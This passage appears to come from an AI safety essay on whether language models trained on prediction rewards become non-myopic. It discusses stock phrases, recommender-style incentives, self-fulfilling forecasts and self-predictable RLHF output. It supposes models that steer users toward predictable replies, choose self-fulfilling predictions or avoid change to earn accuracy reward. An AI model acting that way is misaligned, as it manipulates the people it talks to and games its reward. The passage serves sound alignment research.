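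This fits the definition of non-myopic behaviour in the forum discussion *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models*: giving up some accuracy on early tokens to do better on the completion as a whole. A likelihood reward on the whole sentence wouldn't have this effect, since by the chain rule it is still a sum over tokens. But a model trained with a match reward could drift towards stock phrases when people use it to write.

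It's debatable how much this matters for safety. One participant in that discussion points out that beam search, an old text-generation method that looks for the most probable whole sequence, removes most short-sightedness within a sentence but can hardly affect whether a system is dangerous. In the bridge example, beam search would also choose "Officials declined to comment", but writing a dull sentence is very different from manipulating events.

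### When the model can change the target

The stronger worry applies only if the target depends on what the model does. The forum comment *I don’t think language models will take actions to make future tokens easier to predict* contrasts language models with recommender systems, which try to predict what a user will click. A recommender system can improve its predictions by making the user's tastes more predictable, whereas a language model in training can't change the document it is predicting.

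Live conversation is more like the recommender system. Suppose a model talks to people and is rewarded for predicting their next reply. Its best guess might match 10% of replies to an open question and 70% of replies to a yes-or-no question. If training credits the question with the reward for the later prediction, the model will learn to ask yes-or-no questions. If training rewards only the prediction, or uses recorded conversations, this incentive disappears.

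The simulated company from the last section could create a similar incentive, because the model predicted the company's cash far better when little changed. If the model had also made the company's decisions, with accuracy as its only reward, it could have earned more reward by avoiding changes.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a version of the problem that doesn't require long targets. A prediction can make itself come true, as when a widely believed forecast that a bank will fail causes depositors to withdraw their money. If people act on a model's predictions, the most accurate one may be a self-fulfilling prediction of a stable outcome, and even a model that optimizes only the accuracy of its current prediction has an incentive to choose it. A model that also optimizes the accuracy of later predictions could try to influence which questions it gets asked. Neither incentive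 exists when the model trains on historical text that its predictions never influenced, but nobody can be sure how such a model will behave once its predictions have effects.

A model can change the target most directly when it writes the target itself. Some of the self-confidence rewards that He and colleagues studied are higher when the model finds its own output more probable, so they favour predictable text. These are among the rewards that first raised performance and then made it collapse. RPT, RLPT and RLP avoid this because their targets come from documents. This protection weakens as models write more of the text on the web, though a document written by an earlier model is still fixed by the time a new one trains on it.

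Models that were never rewarded for predictable output may also produce it. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that when models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback continued their own text, their most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. They predicted their own text better than ordinary language models did, even after allowing for its lower diversity. The paper suggests that staying on predictable ground helps a model keep a long text coherent. Predictability would then help a model please human readers, so high self-predictability in a model trained with sentence rewards wouldn't prove that it had learned to steer.
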